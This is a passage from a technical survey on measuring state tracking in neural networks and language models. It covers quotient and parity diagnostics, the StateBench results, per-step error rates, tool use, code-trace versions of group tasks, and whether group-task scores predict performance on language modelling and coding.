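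2. Compute quotient accuracy by replacing each predicted state with its class. Start with the finest quotient, because a network that tracks it also gets the coarser ones right. Then divide exact accuracy by quotient accuracy and compare the result with one over the class size. If no quotient fits, compute pq⁻¹ for the wrong answers and look for a subgroup.
3. Shuffle the inputs and compare the predicted probabilities. The top answer is a poor guide, because a network that is undecided among several states may switch between them for trivial reasons.
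4. Test longer sequences. The S_4 transformer trained for five million updates scored 8.3% at positions 70 to 100 but 4.4% at positions 101 to 128, close to the 4.2% expected from guessing. Its parity rule had not carried over to positions beyond the training length.
5. Report several training runs separately, since their average can fall between two plateaus.

In this invented example, three networks trained on S_4 sequences of length 100, with uniform inputs and a label at every position, have the same average accuracy.

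| Invented measurement | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy, positions 1–100 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Positions correct before the drop | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact accuracy, positions 40–100 | 8.3% | 25% | 25% |
| Parity accuracy, positions 40–100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| S_3 quotient accuracy, positions 40–100 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Change after shuffling, positions 40–100 | 0.01 bits | 0.67 bits | 0.83 bits |
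| Exact accuracy, positions 201–256 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 25% |
| Exact accuracy of two more runs, positions 40–100 | 8.3%, 8.3% | 8.3%, 8.3% | 100%, 100% |

Network 1 solves short sequences but tracks only parity on longer ones. Its S_3 quotient accuracy of 33% is what guessing from parity alone would give, since each parity contains three of the six classes. Shuffling the inputs has almost no effect, so the network is probably counting odd permutations. On still longer sequences it loses track of parity too. The other two runs agree, so this is a typical result for the architecture and training method.

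Network 2 tracks the S_3 quotient, and the large change after shuffling confirms that it uses order. At positions 201 to 256, its accuracy matches what parity alone would give, but we would need the quotient accuracy at those positions to confirm that it tracks only parity there. The other runs stopped at parity, so only one run in three supports the claim that this architecture learns the S_3 quotient.

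Network 3 has the same plateau as Network 2, but neither quotient explains it. Suppose that pq⁻¹ for its wrong answers is (12), (34) or (12)(34), equally often. Together with the identity, these form a subgroup that isn't normal. The network tracks which two positions hold cups A and B, but not which cup is in which. This rule still works at more than twice the training length, and the other two runs solved the task, so Network 3 may have stopped at an intermediate stage. Training it longer would be a better next step than concluding that the architecture cannot track S_4.

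## Testing pretrained language models

A network trained on a state-tracking task learns the symbols, the update rule and the answer format from examples, while a pretrained language model has to pick them up from a prompt. The language model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to state tracking. Its score also depends on whether it is allowed to write out intermediate steps or run code.

### Wording, notation and tokens

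*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) puts the S_3 task into words in two ways. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line, and each update names two people who trade places. In HandSwap, each of three people holds an apple, a banana or nothing, and each update names two people who exchange what they hold. The named people are the moving objects in LinearWorld and the fixed positions in HandSwap. This difference can change the final order. Swapping objects A and B and then objects B and C turns ABC into CAB, while swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns it into BCA.

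The tasks also differ in chance accuracy. The question in LinearWorld is whether one person is to the left or right of another, so guessing gives about 50%. HandSwap has three possible answers, so 50% is well above chance.

Rezaee and colleagues also asked their questions before any swaps. Nearly all the models answered almost perfectly, so they had understood the prompt. This control can also expose a problem with the question itself. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses videos of the cup game. On clips without swaps, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash often described a long series of swaps that never happened and then chose the wrong cup. They were nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the start rather than at the end, although the answer is the same if nothing moves.

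Unfamiliar notation can also cause failures. *PermuFormer* (2026) gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 150 permutation problems in a syntax designed for a specialised network, and a document explaining that syntax. The models had no token limit, and Gemini sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on one problem, but all three reached only moderate accuracy. The paper calls the comparison imperfect because the models had to decode the notation as well as handle the permutations.

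Tokenization can change the task without changing the visible prompt. A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that often contain several characters. If the tokenizer splits 11000 into 110 and 00, the model never receives the five bits as separate inputs. It has to know the parity of each chunk and combine the two. Putting spaces between the digits, or writing a word such as "flip" for each 1, usually gives every update its own token. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) builds its long addition task from short English words and two-digit numbers to keep tokenization errors rare.

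### With and without written steps

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the longest inputs a model can handle without a single mistake, testing every input of each length. GPT-5.2, answering directly and without tools, gave the correct parity for all 30 strings of one to four bits but the wrong parity for the five-bit string 11000. This measure depends heavily on the prompt. On multiplication, Qwen2.5-14B made no mistakes with factors up to 26 under one wording and up to 43 under another. One error is also enough to set the limit, so the parity result shows that GPT-5.2 is unreliable at length 5, not that it usually fails there.

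*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) compared direct answers with written steps on 25 open models. The task was to follow swaps among four boxes holding the letters A to D. In pilots with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost every step wrong. Xin therefore labelled the boxes and had the models restate each swap before writing the new order. The final version used 300 problems for each number of swaps. The table shows some of the instruction-tuned models.

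| Model | 2 swaps, answer only | 4 or more swaps, answer only | 24 swaps, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 5.0% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 4.8% | 85% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 5.0% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 3.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.2% | 1% |

Xin gives chance accuracy as 1/24, or 4.2%. But every problem has an even number of swaps, so a guesser who used parity would be right at least 8.3% of the time. Without written steps, the models scored lower than that. A lack of layers can't explain this result for problems with only four swaps, just as it can't explain Qwen3's failures on A_5.

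Llama 3.2 3B scored far below chance, which usually indicates a problem with the output rather than with state tracking. In a related condition, in which the model continued a partly written solution, 54% of its outputs contained no readable answer.

Some versions of the task stay hard even when the model writes out its steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, the prompt for the A_5 problem names the 60 orientations of an object and lists where each rotation takes every one of them. Qwen3-32B scored 62% with four rotations and 29% with eight, an error rate of 11–14% per step if each rotation is equally likely to go wrong. The smaller Qwen3-14B made a mistake in only one of Xin's 300 problems with 24 swaps, or about one error in 7,200 steps. Looking up a rotation among 60 named orientations is much harder than swapping two letters. Solvability can't explain the difference in error rates, because a model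 that writes out each state makes only one update at a time.

The number of tokens allowed for the steps also matters. On the A_5 problem, chains with a token limit started to help only when the limit reached 512. With a limit of 2,048, Qwen3-32B solved only 7.5% of problems with twelve rotations.

### How StateBench matches its difficulty levels

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, has a version of each problem for all four levels of the hierarchy: write-once, overwriting, solvable and general. Each problem starts as a general sequence that mixes swaps with writes of constant values. A swap takes three updates because it first copies one value into a temporary variable. Replacing updates in this sequence produces the other three versions.

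This invented example starts with a = 3, b = 7 and tmp = 0, and all values are modulo 10. The first three updates swap a and b, and the fourth writes a constant.

| Update | General | Solvable | Overwriting | Write-once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tmp ← a | tmp ← tmp + 3 | tmp ← 3 | tmp ← 0 |
| 2 | a ← b | a ← a + 4 | a ← 7 | a ← 3 |
| 3 | b ← tmp | b ← b + 6 | b ← 3 | b ← 7 |
| 4 | a ← 5 | a ← 5 | a ← 5 | a ← 3 |

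The first three versions all end with a = 5, b = 3 and tmp = 3. In the write-once version, every update repeats the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables and updates, in the same places, so a difference in scores can't come from one version being longer or having more variables to follow.

The sequences have 8 to 64,000 updates, with a median of 49, and the longest prompts have almost a million tokens. Each problem comes in six formats: program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated text. The last format imitates RULER, an older test of long-context reading. Each problem also includes one correct and four incorrect final states, so a model can either choose among them or write out the answer.

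The general level is not a pure group task, because each sequence contains between 1 and 64 constant writes, which erase a variable's earlier value. More importantly, the benchmark uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and swaps among two or four variables generate only solvable groups. The temporary variable doesn't change this, since copying a value into it overwrites its old value. Many problems labelled "general" therefore involve only solvable groups. Attributing a failure to non-solvable groups would require separate scores for 8 and 16 variables.

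The general level also requires a model to track several variables at once, because values move between them. At the solvable level, each variable is a separate counter, so a model can compute its final value without using the others.

### Small models trained directly and Olmo 3

The first experiments trained models with 275 million parameters on StateBench itself, using sequences of 8 to 256 updates, and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The models included transformers with no position encoding, transformers with rotary encoding (which most current language models use), and hybrids that mixed attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

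| Model | Write-once and overwriting | Solvable | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | Learned; accuracy drops just past 256 updates | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | Learned; works to about 10 times the training length | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Perfect, including longer sequences | Perfect, including longer sequences | Learned; accuracy drops just past 256 updates |
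| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Perfect, including longer sequences | Perfect, including longer sequences | Learned; works to about 10 times the training length |

The hybrids behaved much like the Gated DeltaNets they contained. Presenting the general sequences in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference, except that the transformer with rotary encoding improved slightly at the training lengths.

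The next experiments tested pretrained models that had no training on the task. The largest were Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 Hybrid, a version of the same size that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. The answer was one of five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%. Both models did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwriting problems, with accuracy falling as inputs grew longer. On general problems, both scored at chance at every length.

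These are the best scores from the six formats, so the models failed on general problems in every format. In other cases the format made a large difference. On write-once problems, small models were almost perfect in the RULER format and close to chance when the same sequences described spreadsheet cells. A test with only one format could therefore have produced either result.

Olmo 3 Hybrid's failure on general problems doesn't come from its architecture, since a hybrid less than a twenty-fifth of its size learned these problems when trained on them directly. Ordinary pretraining apparently didn't lead the larger model to use this ability, at least when it had to pick an answer without working through the updates first.

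### Gemini, Claude and GPT-6

The last experiments tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write the final state instead of choosing it, so a guess would almost never succeed. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On solvable and general problems, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact scores for each model.

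StateBench prompts have roughly 15 to 25 tokens per update, so the models failed somewhere between a few hundred and about 4,000 updates. Their success on overwriting problems suggests they can read inputs of this length and find the relevant lines.

Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the models' reasoning settings, output limits or access to tools. The results therefore show that these four models failed as the experimenters ran them, but not why. If the models did little or no reasoning, the test would measure what they can do in a few forward passes. A low output limit might have cut a model off before it finished, while under a high limit the main cause of failure would be mistaken or skipped steps. If the models could easily run code, their failures would be surprising, because a short program can carry out any of these updates exactly.

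The experiments also left out Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which are stronger models from the same companies. The results therefore don't establish a limit for the best models available in late 2026.

### Reliability per step

When a model writes out every state, the sequence length it can handle depends mainly on how often it makes a mistake. The right way to measure this error rate is to check whether each state follows correctly from the one the model wrote before it, even if that earlier state was wrong. Comparing every state with the true sequence would count one early mistake again at every later step.

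Suppose a model gets each update wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. It completes T updates without any mistake with probability (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 updates, this is 37%. The final parity is right more often, because a second mistake cancels the first. It is right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which has probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^T) / 2 ≈ 57%.

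In larger groups, mistakes rarely cancel. If a mistake replaces the correct update with a random different element of a group G, the final state is right with probability

1/|G| + (1 − 1/|G|) · (1 − ε|G|/(|G| − 1))^T.

In a task with frequent overwriting, by contrast, an error lasts only until the next write replaces the wrong value with a correct one. The table compares these tasks at an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The memory cell receives a new value once every 100 updates on average.

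| Task | 100 updates | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.0% | 90.9% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| S_3 | 99.0% | 90.6% | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| S_5 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 37.0% | 0.8% |
| Memory cell | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A model with the same reliability per step on both tasks can therefore score 99% on a long overwriting task and fail a group task of the same length. Parity at 10,000 updates is also a poor measure of that reliability, since 57% is so close to the 50% expected from guessing.

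The formulas assume that a model doesn't correct its mistakes. Xin tested this by replacing one state in a partly written solution with a different valid order of the letters. Qwen3 14B continued from the wrong order and gave the wrong answer that follows from it 99.6% of the time. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases.

The assumption of a constant error rate is less safe. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them look up words one at a time and keep a running sum. When Qwen3-32B answered directly, it was almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences. Models made more mistakes later when the experimenters put more wrong sums into the earlier conversation. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect.

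In a second experiment, models received all the words at once and had to give the total. GPT-5, with reasoning, could add up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, these lengths correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini. These error rates are rough estimates, because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't have to write down every partial sum.

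By the same arithmetic, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per update would still leave about two thirds of StateBench answers correct after 4,000 updates. If the models wrote out every step, their error rate would have to be about 1 in 1,000 or higher for accuracy to fall below 2%. GPT-5 could already add more than 2,000 numbers in 2025, so output limits or skipped steps could plausibly explain at least part of the newer models' failure on the solvable level. However, updating up to 16 variables is harder than keeping one sum, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

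Showing that a model is this reliable takes a lot of data. Even if it makes no mistakes in 10,000 steps, its true error rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without a mistake.

### When the model can run code

A model that can run Python doesn't have to track the state itself, because a program of a few lines can store the variables and apply 64,000 updates without error. The test then measures how well the model translates the problem into a program, runs it and reports the result. For many practical purposes, this skill matters more than unaided tracking.

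The model can still make a mistake in translation. For example, its program might treat "swap A and B" as an exchange of positions rather than of cups, and so return BCA instead of CAB in the earlier example. Like a reversed order of composition, this mistake goes undetected if the test sequence is the same forwards and backwards. The program can read the updates directly if they are in a file, but if they are only in the prompt, the model has to copy them into the program's input. On a sequence of 64,000 updates, the copying may be the least reliable step.

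As Sato notes, a model with a calculator may also not use it on a small problem and make the same mistake it would have made without one. Knowing that a model was allowed to use a tool is therefore not enough to interpret its score. Researchers should report how often the model ran a program and give the results with and without tools separately. They should also state the exact model version, prompt format, reasoning setting and output limit, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

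An adequate report might read as follows, with invented numbers: "Without tools, and with at most 32,000 output tokens, the model found the final order in 61 of 200 sequences of 1,000 swaps among five objects. It reached the output limit in 90 others. With Python, it was right in 198 of 200 and ran a program every time." The first score reflects how well the model tracks the order on its own under that limit, and it might improve with a higher limit because 90 answers were unfinished. The score with Python shows that the model understood the problem, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain its failures without tools.

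## How far a score predicts state tracking in code and text

Composing permutations of five objects is rarely useful in itself. Much of the task's importance comes from the claim that the same problem appears in programs, stories and games.

### One problem in three forms

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues rewrite S_5 state tracking as chess, code and story problems. In the story, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and they trade coins in pairs. The code version represents the coins as a list, with a 1 for Carl's coin and a 0 for each dime.

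| Trade | Line of Python | List afterwards | Holder of the odd coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]` | [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] | Carl |
| Alice and Carl | `x[0], x[2] = x[2], x[0]` | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | Alice |
| Alice and Emma | `x[0], x[4] = x[4], x[0]` | [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] | Emma |
| Bob and Dan | `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]` | [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] | Emma |
| Bob and Emma | `x[1], x[4] = x[4], x[1]` | [0, 1, 0, 0, 0] | Bob |

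Python numbers list entries from 0, so Alice's coin is `x[0]`. Merrill and colleagues number the entries from 1 in their example, so in Python their line for the trade between Alice and Carl would swap Bob's and Dan's dimes.

Any sequence of permutations from S_5 can be written as a program of this kind. Each permutation is a product of at most four swaps, so T permutations give at most 4T lines. The lines for each permutation depend only on that permutation, so the translation requires no state tracking. A network that could run every such program could therefore solve the S_5 task. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, transformers and Mamba with a fixed number of layers must fail on some of these programs once the programs are long enough.

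The chess version uses a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8 as the five objects. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Rooks and queens can both make these moves, so the same moves work whichever pieces are on the two squares. After all the swaps, the rook is on a8 exactly when the permutations return the first object to its starting place.

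This reduction requires a notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move. Merrill and colleagues note that standard chess notation may make tracking easier. Standard notation names the piece, so "Rc8" puts the rook on c8 whatever happened before, and the last rook move is enough to find it. This turns the group task into a memory-cell task. The person writing down the game has already done the tracking, since they have to know which piece is on each square to name it.

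### What a reduction proves

The reductions prove that hard programs, stories and games exist, but not how common they are, and Merrill and colleagues limit their conclusion to the worst case. For the group task, random sequences are as hard as the worst ones, but real programs are not random sequences of swaps.

A program is hard for the reason given in the theorem only if it moves at least five values among its variables many times and rarely overwrites them. Tracking repeated swaps of two variables only requires computing parity. A function with 16 swaps among five variables is short enough that a network can compose the swaps in pairs in four rounds.

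The reduction shows that a network able to run every program can solve S_5, but it does not show the reverse. A network with a good score on S_5 may be unable to run most programs, because they also involve arithmetic, function calls and memory that grows with the input. Even on a program that only permutes five values, the network would still have to learn to read the code.

### How sensitive code is

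*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* looks for group-like structure in CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions, each with an input and the expected output. For each function, the study traced its execution on the given input and unrolled any loops into a list of steps. It then counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In a program that sets x to 4, then sets x to 9 and returns it, changing the first value has no effect, so the first step doesn't count. If the second line adds 9 to x instead, both steps count.

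The functions' sensitivity had two peaks, one very low and one very high, with the other functions spread between them. For comparison, the median sensitivity in StateBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 for write-once and overwriting problems, 0.76 for solvable ones and 0.75 for general ones. Within the general level, models made more mistakes on the more sensitive problems, even if they had learned the task at the training lengths.

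The paper concludes that periodic state tracking, the kind that groups require, is important for evaluating code. The high peak is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The argument relies on a theorem about how sensitivity grows with length, but each CruxEval function provides only one measurement at one length. High sensitivity can also occur without any group. If a loop copies a string one character at a time, every step affects the output, but each output character depends on only one input character.

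The method probably also misses changes that would send the program down a different branch, because it follows a single path through each function. CruxEval's functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, and a language model wrote them, so they are weak evidence about large programs written by people. The paper leaves open where periodic tracking occurs in natural data and how much it explains the differences between architectures.

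### Group tasks as code traces

Another approach is to make the group task more like the text that language models learn from. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns permutations into transcripts of an interactive Python session. Commands rearrange the variables, and occasional print statements show some of their values. The network learns by predicting the next token, so the printed values serve as labels. No print shows every variable, because that would make all earlier commands irrelevant, much as a reset does.

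Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on S_5 transcripts with 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, accuracy fell quickly as the prints went from one after every command to one after every four. With arbitrary permutations, the model failed once the prints were spread out.

The next experiment trained three networks with 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 transcripts. Each transcript had 8 to 64 commands, with a print after every one, two, four or eight commands. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task with all five random seeds. It also tracked the state reliably in transcripts of 128 commands with a print every 16, while a transformer and a DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not. The difference between these architectures on group tasks therefore persists even when the labels are sparse and the input looks like code.

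In the successful DeltaNet, a single head, or attention-like unit, did the tracking. It almost always set β to 2, the value that produces a reflection. When Siems and colleagues capped β at 1 in that head, accuracy fell sharply, but capping it in any other head in that layer made no difference.

These transcripts still contain only permutations of a few variables. Siems and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out parsing, control flow and memory management.

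### When an update is hidden

In a group test, the network receives every update, but a program may depend on a random number, a file or a reply from another computer. Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps the two values in a list [a, b] if a random number is below 0.5, so that each order then has probability 1/2. If the program then prints the first value and it is still a, the original order is certain again.

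In general, a network has to keep a probability for each possible state, which together make up its belief. After a print, it should set the probabilities of the excluded states to zero and divide the others by their sum. If b is the old belief and R is the set of states that the print allows, the new belief is

b′(q) = b(q) / Σ_{r in R} b(r) for q in R, and b′(q) = 0 otherwise.

The division is a problem for a linear recurrent network because the network's update can't depend on the current state in this way. The network can leave the division to the readout, but then its numbers shrink whenever a print rules out a state. Suppose a system is in state 2 or 3 with equal probability. A hidden update moves it to state 1 with probability 1/2, and a print then shows that it is not in state 1.

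| Point in the sequence | Correct belief | Linear network without division |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| After the hidden update | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| After the print | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| After another update and print | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |

In standard 16-bit floating point, all three numbers reach zero after 24 rounds. Doubling them at every print would prevent that in this sequence, but it would make them grow without limit in a program whose prints added no information.

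For permutations, the network could instead store a table of the probability that each position holds each object. A print that shows object 2 in position 2 sets that entry directly to 1, which keeps it from fading. But if the program repeatedly makes a possible swap of objects 2 and 3 and then prints position 2, and the print always shows object 2, no print directly shows object 3's position. The entry for object 3 in position 3 should return to 1 after each print, but it halves every time. The table works well if the prints show every object regularly.

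In principle, the network could avoid the division by treating each rounded table as a separate state, but with ten objects and ten levels of probability, it would need about 10^81 states.

Siems and colleagues support this part with analysis rather than training runs. The analysis covers two natural ways of storing a belief, so it doesn't prove that every linear network must fail. But it identifies a skill that group tests can't measure, because the updates in those tests are never hidden. A nonlinear recurrent network can do the division at every step, so it might handle such programs better than a linear network with the same perfect score on S_5.

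### Overwriting and looking up values

In everyday life, people often track values that replace earlier ones, such as a new address, a rescheduled meeting or a corrected total. A group test never requires a network to discard anything, so it can miss an inability to do so. AUSSM, for example, can count modulo 6, but one layer can't erase what distinguishes two histories, because its multipliers all have magnitude 1 and can never shrink the difference between two hidden states.

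Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested whether networks can keep track of a single bit as it is overwritten. Their sequences contain 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network has to give the most recently written bit. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and the rest were evenly split between "write" and "read". In the test sequences, either 98% or 10% of the instructions were "ignore".

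Transformers looked perfect on new sequences with the same proportions as the training data, but made occasional mistakes on both kinds of unusual sequence. The number of mistakes varied between random seeds and during a single training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data was perfect in all 100 runs.

The task is difficult partly because long gaps without a "write" were rare in training. Late in a training sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions is a "write" is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. When 98% of instructions are "ignore", the chance is 37%. But the rarity of long gaps doesn't explain the mistakes on sequences with many writes, where the gaps are short. Liu and colleagues found that attention can spread over too many positions, and that forcing it onto fewer positions can put most of it on the wrong "write".

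The experiments covered 10,625 transformers. Some changes to the architecture or training method reduced errors by orders of magnitude, but including the rare kinds of sequence in the training data worked best. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs made no errors in the tests.

Later work makes this look less like a fixed weakness of transformers. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that transformers solved the task almost perfectly with ALiBi, a position encoding that makes attention favour recent positions, or with a scheme called NAPE. They generalized poorly to sequences eight times the training length with the more common rotary encoding.

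Pretrained models have had a similar problem with overwritten values in text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values for several keys, such as "tools" or "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy fell toward zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of overwritten values, although the correct values came just before the question. Instructions to forget earlier values didn't solve the problem. When the instruction named a key, the model's errors for that key clustered around the point where the instruction appeared.

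*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared two kinds of interference in 39 models. In every model, old values disrupted recall of new values more than new values disrupted recall of old ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. The stronger models in the StateBench tests did well on overwriting, so the problem may have shrunk. However, StateBench uses at most 16 variables, while some experiments in *Unable to Forget* used 46 keys.

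Group tests also leave out looking up stored values, which code requires. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines lookup with state tracking in a task called state-based recall. Each program contains a list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the bit at the position one of them holds.

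A transformer and a recurrent network built from Gated DeltaNet layers both got worse as this task grew, but a hybrid of the two stayed essentially perfect. The recurrent network tracked swaps almost perfectly, but when it only had to find one entry in a list of 128 bits, it was right only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer was almost perfect at the lookup but failed at long sequences of swaps. Testing only the swaps would have made the recurrent network look like the better choice for running code.

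### Effects on language modelling and coding

If group tasks measure something that ordinary text and code require, networks designed to solve them should also be better language models. Grazzi and colleagues tested this by training DeltaNet and Mamba on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without negative eigenvalues. Allowing negative eigenvalues had raised parity scores from about zero to perfect, but it had little effect on standard language benchmarks. The average score fell from 46.1 to 45.8 for DeltaNet with 340 million parameters and rose from 47.3 to 48.2 for Mamba.

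Grazzi and colleagues expected negative eigenvalues to help most clearly with code and mathematics. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues predicted both kinds of text better than the original DeltaNet when sequences were longer than those used in training. But the modified networks were slightly worse than the originals on held-out text of the kind used in training.

*DeltaProduct* reports better average results in language modelling as the number of updates per token increases, and much better predictions beyond the training length. More updates let the network represent more complex permutations, but they also let it forget faster. A DeltaNet with an n-dimensional state needs n updates to clear it completely, so with k updates per token this takes n/k tokens. The paper suggests that faster forgetting explains the improvement on long texts, so the benefit may come from resets rather than group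 tracking.

A larger comparison is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that failed the general level of StateBench. Olmo Hybrid replaces three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The two models were trained with closely matched but not identical settings. Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The table lists Olmo 3's score first and Olmo Hybrid's second. Mid-training is a shorter phase on selected data.

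| Test | After pretraining | After mid-training | After long-context training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
| LBPP, a separate coding test | 6.3 / 2.9 | 17.8 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 16.8 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder knowledge test | 31.2 / 35.7 | 36.6 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 41.7 |

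The hybrid improved most on knowledge questions and least on code, where state tracking should matter most. These scores therefore support the architecture but provide little evidence that its ability to track permutations caused the improvement.

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory that could explain improvements on unrelated tests. They treat language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, some much more common in text than others. A network that can't represent the rule for a task has to memorise many cases instead, which takes more data and parameters. A more expressive network can use those resources to learn other tasks, including ones that both networks can represent.

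Merrill and colleagues also tested this explanation more directly by comparing Gated DeltaNets with and without negative eigenvalues. On the small swapping task, a hybrid without them scored only 36% after 128 updates, while the full version was nearly perfect. But as language models of up to a billion parameters, the two versions improved with scale in almost the same way. They describe this result as "in potential disagreement with theory".

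Gated DeltaNet may help for reasons unrelated to expressive power. Or it may help because, even without negative eigenvalues, it can represent some problems that transformers can't, an explanation Merrill and colleagues also raise. Either way, the ability that mattered most on the group task had almost no effect on language modelling.

### Parity solvers and theorem provers

A system can also do well on a group task with very little general ability, since a single number that changes sign is enough for parity. A perfect parity score doesn't predict success on other arithmetic tasks. Grazzi and colleagues also tested a nonlinear recurrent network and a task that uses arithmetic with brackets, and the table adds these results to the scores given earlier. As before, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

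| Network | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |

Evidence for the opposite combination, strong reasoning with poor state tracking, is less direct. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. It also describes an algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network, which settled a problem that had been open for decades. Khanna and colleagues credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

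Anthropic and OpenAI also made three of the four models that fell to chance on long StateBench problems. But StateBench did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, and Aaronson does not name the models behind the VP ≠ VNP proofs, so these results do not show that the same AI system can prove major theorems and still be unable to follow a few thousand variable updates.

Astra worked on the network problem at its highest effort settings, while the settings used for the StateBench models are unknown. A system that writes down intermediate results and checks them can prove a theorem without holding a long chain of states internally. To show that theorem proving and state tracking are separate abilities, researchers would have to give the same model both kinds of problem, with the same tools and reasoning limit.
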